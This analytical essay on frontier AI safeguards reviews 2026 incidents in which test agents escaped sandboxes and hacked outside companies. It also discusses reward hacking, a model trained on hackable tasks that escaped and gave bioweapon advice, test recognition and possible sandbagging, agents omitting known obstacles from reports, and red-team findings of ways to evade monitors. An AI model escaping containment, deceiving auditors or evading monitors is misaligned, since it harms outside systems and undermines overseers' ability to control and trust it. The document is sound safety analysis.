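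Meta's incident also began with a misconfigured Irregular environment. The company disclosed little except that its model had exploited a flaw in an outside service. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, broke into an unnamed company and altered its internal systems. Meta said it was investigating. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked how Meta contains its models, how it detects unusual behaviour and who may authorise weaker safeguards for a test.

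### Negligence or misalignment

Ordinary negligence explains much of this. On WUWM (2026), a US radio station, the reporter Huo Jingnan attributed Meta's case to "basically human error", because the model did not have to hack its way out of anything. Anthropic at first considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. Even at OpenAI, where the agents did break out, a team had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. The company also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it didn't run them on these tests. It found that the monitors it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because by then OpenAI had used hindsight to improve at least some of its monitoring.

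But carelessness explains only how the agents got the opportunity. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after its first account, adds two faults in the models themselves. One is motivated reasoning, which may have led them to explain away evidence that their targets were real. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. OpenAI's agents showed something similar. One reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it took as authorisation.

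The Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and cost little, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) believes that a more capable swarm of agents that was just as misaligned could have caused a catastrophe. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage.

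This forecast assumes that misalignment stays constant while capability grows and that safeguards do not keep up, and neither is certain. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Such a large reduction from measures the company already had supports the negligence reading for present models, but it is less reassuring about future ones. If developers run a hundred times as many agents, a hundredfold reduction in the rate leaves the number of attacks unchanged, and each attack could do more damage.

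The choice of safeguards depends on whether the incidents came from an uncontrollable technology or from what the newsletter writer Alberto calls "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence". Alberto mentions both explanations but considers the difference irrelevant to why Amodei's appeal was well timed. Closing the internet connection would have prevented Anthropic's three incidents and Meta's. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents still got out by combining unknown flaws. Better-run tests would have helped there too, but OpenAI also needed a model less inclined to look for a way out.

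### Training that is good enough

Training is good enough for present models if it makes harmful behavior rare enough for other safeguards to handle what remains. This requires that the people or programs grading the model can tell good work from cheating, which becomes harder as the model's abilities exceed theirs. Shah and colleagues therefore plan to use AI to help with supervision.

Current models already exploit flaws in how their training tasks are graded, which is known as reward hacking. If a flaw lets a model pass a task without doing the work, each successful cheat earns a reward, which makes the model more likely to cheat again. OpenAI found that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files or grading code, became more common during one of the training runs behind its research model.

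Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own training environments that it knew to be open to cheating, to test how much damage such tasks can do. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. A normal training run contains a much smaller share of faulty tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how a normally trained model will behave. But the before-and-after comparison is good evidence that faulty tasks can cause this behaviour.

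Finding the faulty tasks takes a lot of work. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began addressing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned. By spring the company was creating training environments faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month in April and flagged over 10% of the environments for cheating, broken tasks or wrong settings. Some flawed environments stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

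OpenAI is also trying to change what a model does when it can't succeed. It has begun rewarding models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If this works, an agent facing one of the 198 unsolved tasks would give up instead of looking for the answer on another company's servers.

### Narrow permissions

Permissions limit the damage when training fails, as long as the model can't get more access than people gave it. That condition failed at OpenAI because one shared service was connected to the internet. OpenAI has since been separating its sandboxes further so that breaking one part will no longer be enough to reach the internet or another internal network.

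Anthropic has asked outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to cut off internet access by default and to verify this before every test. It also asks them to first have the model try to escape under close supervision, so that they find any holes before the real test. Testers should also confirm that each task can be solved, because an agent that can't reach its target will often look for another. Anthropic advises telling the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second statement may be untrue, and Claude treated real systems as simulated partly because it had been given a false claim of this kind.

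People sometimes give a model too much access on purpose. In the incident that the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in August, the testers had deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the live internet. Anthropic now wants to establish with testers beforehand whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its limits.

Permissions work better in ordinary office tasks, where the model usually has no reason to bypass them. OpenAI lets companies restrict GPT-6 Astra to approved websites and applications, and require human approval for consequential actions. In a test of mishaps such as deleting data or sharing a dashboard too widely, Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Extra confirmation and automated review improved the results further.

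### Logging and review

Logs are useful only if somebody reads them in time. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. It found its break-ins in late July, although the earliest dated from April. If six runs contained break-ins, as at Anthropic, a developer that reviewed a random 10% of its transcripts would have a 53% chance of missing all six.

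Both companies have moved towards checking every run while it is in progress. Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and tests where a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It wants severe alerts to eventually trigger a shutdown automatically, because agents can do a lot in half an hour.

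This kind of review relies on harmful conduct looking different from ordinary work. A break-in usually does, but sabotage of research might not. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's concern that a model could alter test results, plant vulnerabilities in research software or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments. This would cause no immediate harm, but it could weaken the safety measures for later models. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public that it rates High for AI self-improvement. In some tests it was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

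### Audits before release

An alignment audit puts a model in situations where it could misbehave and measures how often it does. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and in most of them the model could succeed only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The smaller Opus 5.5 did so about as often as Mythos 5.2.

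OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work. For example, an agent might summarize a set of documents without mentioning that it couldn't open one of them. Each omission may be minor, but people rely on an agent's reports when they can't check everything it does.

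These scores are reliable only if a model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test, and recognition is becoming more common. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected a test. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

By a rough calculation, Mythos 5.2 would score 3.1% if it recognised about 85% of the scenarios as tests. This assumes that it never escapes when it recognises a test and otherwise escapes as often as Mythos 5.1 did. Both assumptions are extreme, and better training may well explain most of the improvement. But to work out how much it explains, Anthropic would need to know how often the model recognises a test without mentioning it.

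thezvi argues that GPT-6.2 Astra's unchanged scores suggest OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests are becoming more misleading while the demands on the model grow. OpenAI partly agrees. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

Anthropic and outside evaluators tested Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic rated the risk of the model behaving unsafely in high-stakes situations as low. It supports the rating with a list of claims that it updates for each new model. In the latest update, the model's greater ability weakened several claims, including one about what it could do covertly, but Anthropic considered the remaining support more than enough. Thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the rating but worries that the company could dismiss each small change and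 so keep relying on an argument long after it has stopped being true.

Interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, might help detect a model that behaves well only for the audit. Anthropic is using it to find out whether the models in its July disclosure internally represented the internet as real, and is also rerunning them with small changes to their surroundings. A month after the disclosure, it had not settled the main questions. Interpretability depends on researchers recognising the relevant pattern among a model's internal numbers, and on more capable models forming patterns similar to those already known. Shah and colleagues treat it as a way to strengthen other safeguards, which seems about right for now.

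### Reporting incidents

One developer's report can lead another to discover problems of its own. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure and had identified all three incidents by the following day. Neither of the two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed the intrusions. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the "motives" behind the agents' behaviour in the worst cases. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

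Developers can rely on learning from incidents only while models are too weak to do irreparable harm the first time something goes wrong, and only if warnings reach someone with the authority to act. A team at OpenAI saw the message board in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI is now setting clearer rules for when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

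## Testing whether the safeguards are strong enough

A developer with filters, permissions, monitors and rules about who can stop a run still has to judge whether these safeguards are enough for a particular model. A safety case sets out that judgement as an argument, so that other people can check it for mistakes.

### Building a safety case and attacking it

The main claim has to be precise enough that it could turn out false. "The model is safe" is too vague. A developer might claim that over the next six months nobody with only an undergraduate science degree will get enough help from its chatbot to make a nerve agent. The developer then breaks this claim into smaller ones until it has evidence for each. It might argue that the filter stops nearly all such questions, that staff close the accounts of people who keep trying, and that nobody can reach the model without going through the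 filter.

A critic looks for ways the harm could still happen even if all the evidence is correct. For example, the testers may have been less skilled than a real attacker, or a banned user may open another account. The weakest step in the argument is probably the claim that there is no way around the filter. The developer can measure how often the filter fails, but it can only check the routes into the model that someone has thought of. Raising the filter's success rate from 95% to 99% doesn't close a route that bypasses it.

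In August 2026 Anthropic published a much more elaborate case, arguing that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe on purpose. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through it claim by claim. Anthropic separates the misalignment it knows about from two unknown kinds, one that would affect a model's behaviour in many settings and one that would appear only in particular settings. For each kind, the expected harm is

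chance that it exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

and the total risk is the sum. Nobody disputes the formula, but it is easy to misuse, because the last factor depends on the first. Suppose a developer gives widespread hidden misalignment a 1% chance and expects its safeguards to prevent 90% of the harm. The product is 0.1% of a catastrophe. But misalignment that is both widespread and unknown must already have got past the tests and the monitors. If safeguards that had missed it for months would prevent only 20% of the harm, the product is 0.8%. thezvi makes this objection without the numbers, and it seems right. Anthropic partly allows for it by calling prevention only "somewhat likely" in this case.

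Several of Anthropic's claims also depend on the claim that its models are bad at reasoning and acting covertly. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. The evidence is that the models do badly in tests of these skills, which is less convincing if a model might hide the skills during a test.

thezvi also objects to the list of threats. Anthropic considers eight ways a model could cause a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company, and argues that each is unlikely. Since it designed its safeguards with these eight in mind, success against them is poor evidence about a ninth. The list also leaves out harm that a model does as a side effect of pursuing something else, which describes much of what OpenAI's agents did before and during the Hugging Face attack. Every threat model leaves something out, but a developer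 could at least try its safeguards on scenarios that their designers have never seen.

### Cannot, would not, would be stopped

Evidence in a safety case can support the argument that the model cannot cause the harm, that it would not, or that something would stop it.

| Argument | Typical evidence | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do it | Failure in tests of dangerous ability | Growing ability, or deliberate failure |
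| The model would not do it | Good behaviour in audits, and knowledge of what training rewarded | Recognition of tests |
| Safeguards would stop it | Failed attacks on filters, monitors and permissions | Routes nobody tested, or a model that understands its monitoring |

The argument that a model can't cause harm weakens first, because developers are trying to make models more capable. It fails for some harms sooner than for others, since a model may be able to attack a company's network long before it can design a pathogen. Anthropic accepts in its scaling policy that an argument that a model won't commit sabotage may at first be simple and rely heavily on what models can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the company expects to also need monitoring, limits on the model's access, and evidence about its inclinations.

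The evidence for "would not" is mostly indirect. The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its sabotage case with experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty researchers have had in deliberately producing subtly misaligned models, before turning to audits of the model itself. By April, Anthropic had seen a model take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases with earlier versions, conceal what it was doing. Anthropic still rated the risk very low, though higher than before.

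This argument also weakens as models become more capable, because they recognise audits more often. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's concern that a model might sandbag to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. Models may understand that monitoring better than researchers think, which would weaken the third argument too.

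The argument that a model would be stopped if it tried to do harm will probably remain valid longest. A developer can improve its monitors as the model improves, and can test them without trusting the model, by having people attack them or by ordering a model to misbehave. The argument holds only while the people and programs doing the monitoring can recognise harmful actions.

### The arithmetic of layers

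Developers usually rely on several safeguards at once. Suppose that a filter, an automated monitor and a human reviewer each miss 10% of harmful attempts. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. Now suppose that 2% of the time a common cause, such as a wrong setting, defeats all three. The share becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1%, which is 21 times as high. Almost all of this comes from the common cause, so improving the layers one by one hardly matters. Halving each layer's miss rate lowers the total only to 2.0%, and so does adding a fourth layer that the same fault would disable. Halving the common cause lowers it to 1.1%.

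Even a 0.1% failure rate is significant if an attacker can try many times. The chance of at least one success in a thousand independent attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. At a 2.1% failure rate, the chance reaches 50% after 33 attempts. Limiting attempts is therefore a safeguard in its own right. If staff close an account after ten attempts, its owner has only a 1% chance of success at a 0.1% failure rate.

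Real common causes tend to persist, which makes them worse than this calculation suggests. A fault that is present 2% of the time may mean 51 safe weeks and one week in which everything gets through. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a fault that lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A flag meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so the records that should have revealed the fault didn't exist. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers whom Anthropic worries about.

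Anthropic later had a model read everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse. This is good evidence that little harm occurred, but not that the safeguards were adequate, because for eleven months safety depended on nobody in a large group attempting misuse. Anthropic concluded that other faults of this kind were more likely than it had thought. Its February Risk Report, published while the filters were off, had not treated these platforms as a source of risk.

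Testing each layer separately would never have found the flag. A developer needs to send harmful requests through the whole system, by every route that real users have, and count how many succeed. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is under 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 failed attempts. Showing that an attacker with a thousand attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding even once takes nearly 60,000. These figures hold only if the test attempts resemble those of real attackers, who will not choose their methods at random.

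### What hired attackers have found

Because skilled attackers learn from each failure, red teams (people who attack a system to test it) often report how long it took to break a system rather than how many attempts it took. Hours are hard to compare across teams. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in a brief test, while bounty hunters did not find one in over 1,000 hours. A safety case that cites hours of effort should state who did the testing and how much access they had.

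Attackers often succeed by combining weaknesses that look harmless separately. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of its ChatGPT Agent by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. The centre found two new security flaws but at first thought other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. It would have let an intruder control the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonate its user on other websites. A tester who rated each flaw separately would probably have passed the system.

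Monitors for a company's own agents have also done poorly against a few weeks of outside effort. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research then each sent one person to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape their restrictions and act with a user's full permissions. The researchers had access to internal code and documents, so these flaws would be harder for an outsider to find. But the monitors are meant to catch agents working inside the company, which may have some of the same access.

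### Risk Reports

Most developers publish their evidence in system cards, which describe the tests on a new model when it comes out. Anthropic's Risk Reports appear every three to six months and cover all its public models together, as well as internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic's policy requires each report to state the risk that remains after safeguards, explain whether the benefits justify it, and disclose where the company departed from practices it previously described. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether to go ahead. If their main justification is that other companies' models pose the same risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body at the company, must also approve.

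The 186-page August report discloses a good deal that Anthropic could have withheld, including the contractors and an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but the break-ins during hacking tests had made it less sure of them. This change was sensible because the arguments had failed to predict the break-ins.

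Comparing only the verdicts of successive reports can still mislead a reader. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers those that could replace a scarce expert. According to The Next Web, the company acknowledges that its models may give significant help but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. The narrower definition may be better, but a critic should check whether the claim has changed before judging the evidence for it.

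METR has reviewed several of these reports, usually with access to unpublished material, and has tended to accept the conclusion but not the argument. In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 staff because most of its tests had become too easy to be informative. One of the 16 did not answer, and Anthropic counted that as a "no". Even if the other 15 had all said no, up to 18% of staff could have thought otherwise, at 95% confidence. METR added that the argument overlooked the danger of research speeding up a great deal before AI automates it fully. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but agreed with it because of what people had learned about the model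 since its release.

The same thing happened with the August report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarises METR's October review as questioning the method but affirming that the risk from misalignment was low. In November METR found that the public version "overall understates" how much Anthropic's research was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The argument has to be sound as well as the conclusion, because a developer that reaches the right answer for bad reasons will probably keep giving it after it has become wrong.

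Other developers' documents get less outside review. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports and resigned in the autumn because he thought AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. He knew how the company produced the reports, though his resignation doesn't show that they were inaccurate. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. Each company also decided which of its unpublished information METR could disclose.

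### Who does the judging

A developer knows its own systems best, but it also has the most to gain from finding them safe. Its policy may also let it decide when outsiders can check. Anthropic must obtain an external review only if a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a model that, in Anthropic's judgement, has crossed the threshold for automated research. The company said in August that it had not reached that threshold. The Trust can also demand a review at any time, but it had not asked for one of the August report. METR's reviews of that report therefore went beyond what the policy required.

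Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review a draft of the August report, with access to internal messages, documents and code. In 24 minutes, the model criticized one section as more reassuring than the full record justified and objected to Anthropic's removal of an incident that the model considered especially informative about alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. A reviewer that can search a company's records this fast is useful for finding omissions, but its approval is much less useful because a misaligned model would have a reason to approve.

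In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would have them too. Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture for this work and that the two already run a joint business group. Some evaluators have argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses, a standard Accenture would not meet.

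In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk staff. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluator, with only METR in the top tier. OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms for OpenAI's four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

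| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tier at Anthropic, such as SecureBio | Narrow reviews | Needs Anthropic's permission |
| Middle tier at Anthropic | More information | No permission needed |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's | Anthropic can remove only narrow categories, such as customer data |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records, and approved staff | OpenAI can remove confidential information but not unfavourable findings |
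| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and alignment tests, for six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI only uses internally |

Apollo's task is in effect to attack a safety case. A team of six has four months to assess whether training rewarded models for subverting safeguards, whether hard tests can provoke them to, whether they have tried to in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal such attempts. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than it had proposed. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

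These are useful projects, but they fall short of what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff outside an approved list. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. OpenAI replies that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

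With a narrow scope, evaluators can answer a definite question in a few months. But thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. If a warning had not reached the right people, like the one about the agents' message board, an evaluator would most likely learn of it from internal messages or a chance conversation. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information while working with outsiders, which may make others reluctant to talk. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators investigating that attack.

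Companies have a real reason for secrecy, since an evaluator who works at several of them could carry methods from one to another. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Even so, the terms for redactions have improved. After their summer exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood could publish only a broad summary of a 61-page report and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. METR can now describe the kind of material Anthropic removes and say whether it agrees, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

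An evaluator can do without AI companies' money more easily than without the access they provide. METR takes no payment from AI companies and raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, but much of its work needs access and computing credit that the companies supply. Anthropic's policy rules out reviewers whose success depends entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. An organisation with other funding can survive losing one company's cooperation, but it would also lose most of its ability to examine that company.

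The shortage of qualified people may be the hardest problem to fix quickly. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. METR is embedded at both Anthropic and OpenAI, reviews Anthropic's reports and helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Two reviewers who each miss a flaw 30% of the time would both miss it 9% of the time if their errors are independent, but that figure could be close to 30% if they share methods and assumptions.

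Evaluators also can't make a company act on what they find. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testing can change what companies do only if it comes with common standards and an obligation to fix deficiencies. After the summer exercise, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using, but the two groups had not verified the fixes when they published their summary in October.

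## What safeguards cost a developer, and when adopting them pays

Unless the law requires it, a developer will add a safeguard or fix a weak one only if it expects the benefits to exceed the cost, or if it cares enough about safety to accept a loss. Anthropic had to disclose its finances before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and those documents contain some of the best published figures on what safeguards cost, but far less information on what they earn.

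### The costs

Classifiers need computing power, which is Anthropic's largest expense. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, equal to 55% of its revenue. If all of that had gone to answering customers, classifiers like Anthropic's original ones, which added 23.7% to the computing power needed, would have cost about $2.1 billion over the six months, and the latest design about $75 million. Both estimates are too high because training also uses computing power.

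Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in a sample week in July, safety research used about 6% of the computing power Anthropic devoted to AI research, and 12% of the computing power for research that AI itself carried out. When work helped safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so the true share may be higher. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* adds that safety research competes with model development for money and skilled researchers. Anthropic has not published how many dollars it spends on safety research.

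Anthropic had about 5,300 staff in September and $6.6 million in yearly revenue per employee, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Moving an engineer from building products to building monitors therefore probably costs the company more than the engineer's salary. The cost is still likely to be far below $6.6 million, because that revenue also depends on chips and years of earlier work.

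Strict filters lose customers, and Amodei says that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's biology safeguards as a selling point against it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility*. Anthropic's 30-day storage rule may also have put off some businesses. Mowshowitz mentions the rule among the company's troubles in the third quarter, when revenue growth fell from 145% to 45%. But customers also disliked several of Anthropic's models that summer, and OpenAI had released a strong competitor, so it is unclear how much revenue, if any, the storage rule cost.

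A developer that bans customers for misusing a model loses the revenue they bring in. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. The company keeps earning from these customers while it investigates them, which gives it a reason to investigate slowly. The loss from a ban is smaller than the lost revenue, because the company no longer has to serve that customer. The loss may be close to nothing when chips are too scarce to meet demand, because another customer can use the capacity that the ban frees. Observer's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Charts Leaner A.I. Strategy* (2026) quotes the company's president as preferring slightly more demand than Anthropic can serve.

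Delay is probably the largest cost. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Growth of 45% a quarter is about 13% a month. If holding a model back for a month delayed all revenue growth by a month, revenue would be about 12% lower than otherwise. At third-quarter sales of $5.6 billion a month, the company would lose roughly $650 million every month until it caught up. This estimate may be too high, because customers keep using older models while they wait, or too low if some of them switch permanently to a rival.

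Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not put them on general sale until June, after strengthening its safeguards against hacking. Amodei thinks this "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In October, about eight months after Anthropic first had these models, it said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had kept Mythos off general sale for about half of that time.

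Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for another model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. Anthropic warns in its filing that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). In late September, OpenAI also held back a new model that had done poorly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

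A developer can also lose business by limiting what customers may do with its models. Anthropic withdrew from a Pentagon contract that involved domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI took the contract over. The government then blacklisted Anthropic's technology, according to The Straits Times' *From anti-war physicist to AI power broker*. When a rival supplies the same service on looser terms, the careful developer loses business because of its limits, and they do little to protect the public.

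### What a developer gets in return

Customers may pay for safeguards, but mostly for those that protect them. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Amodei's view that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand. This is plausible for a company that lets an agent alter its databases, since it would suffer if the agent deleted them. But the same company gains nothing directly from a filter that stops a stranger from making a pathogen, and if the company works in biology, the filter gets in its way.

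Sales figures don't settle how much customers will pay for safeguards. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open-weight models processed more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April, while Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Customers pay a premium for Anthropic's Claude, but it may be for the model's ability. Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that Anthropic calls the returns on safety spending unclear but also states a belief that "the market will reward it".

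Avoiding incidents is a more definite gain. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes the filing on the possible need to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". The jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found kept Fable 5 off the market for almost three weeks. After its models broke into outside systems, the developer suspended some hacking tests and some of its riskier training. A developer bears these losses itself, so it has good reason to prevent frequent, visible failures.

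Anthropic warns investors that an incident involving any company's frontier AI could harm the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. One company's safeguards therefore also benefit its competitors, who pay nothing for them. Because a company's own safeguards can't fully protect it from the effects of another company's incident, it has a commercial reason to want rules for everyone.

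Anthropic accepts that people could sue it over harm its models cause, and doubts that its insurance would be adequate, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Whether the threat of lawsuits changes its decisions depends on how much of a disaster's cost it would have to pay.

### How much of the loss a developer must bear

The numbers in this example are invented. A safeguard costs $300 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 0.5%. The disaster would do $100 billion of damage, of which the developer would bear $5 billion through lawsuits and lost business. The safeguard lowers the chance by 1.5 percentage points, so each year it is worth

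0.015 × $5 billion = $75 million to the developer

0.015 × $100 billion = $1.5 billion to society

The developer declines to adopt the safeguard, although the safeguard's benefit to society is five times its cost. It would adopt the safeguard only if it bore at least $20 billion of the damage ($300 million / 0.015), a fifth of the total. Other private gains could also make adoption worthwhile. If the safeguard brought in an extra $225 million of profit a year, the developer would adopt it even if it bore only $5 billion of the damage.

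A developer might bear so little because victims can't prove which model helped the attacker, because the harm is spread too thinly for anyone to sue, or because the company can't pay. Anthropic could pay more than most, since it had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Its shareholders would also lose if a disaster lowered the share price. The stock-market listing valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so a 1.3% fall would cost them about $20 billion. In this example, a developer as large as Anthropic might well adopt the safeguard without any lawsuit, while a start-up worth $5 billion would not.

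Even the largest company has too little at stake in the worst disasters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a $300 million safeguard lowers the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points a year. That is worth $1 billion to society. A company worth $1.5 trillion can lose no more than that, so it gains at most $150 million from the safeguard and won't adopt it. Stricter liability can't fix this, because the company can't pay more than it is worth.

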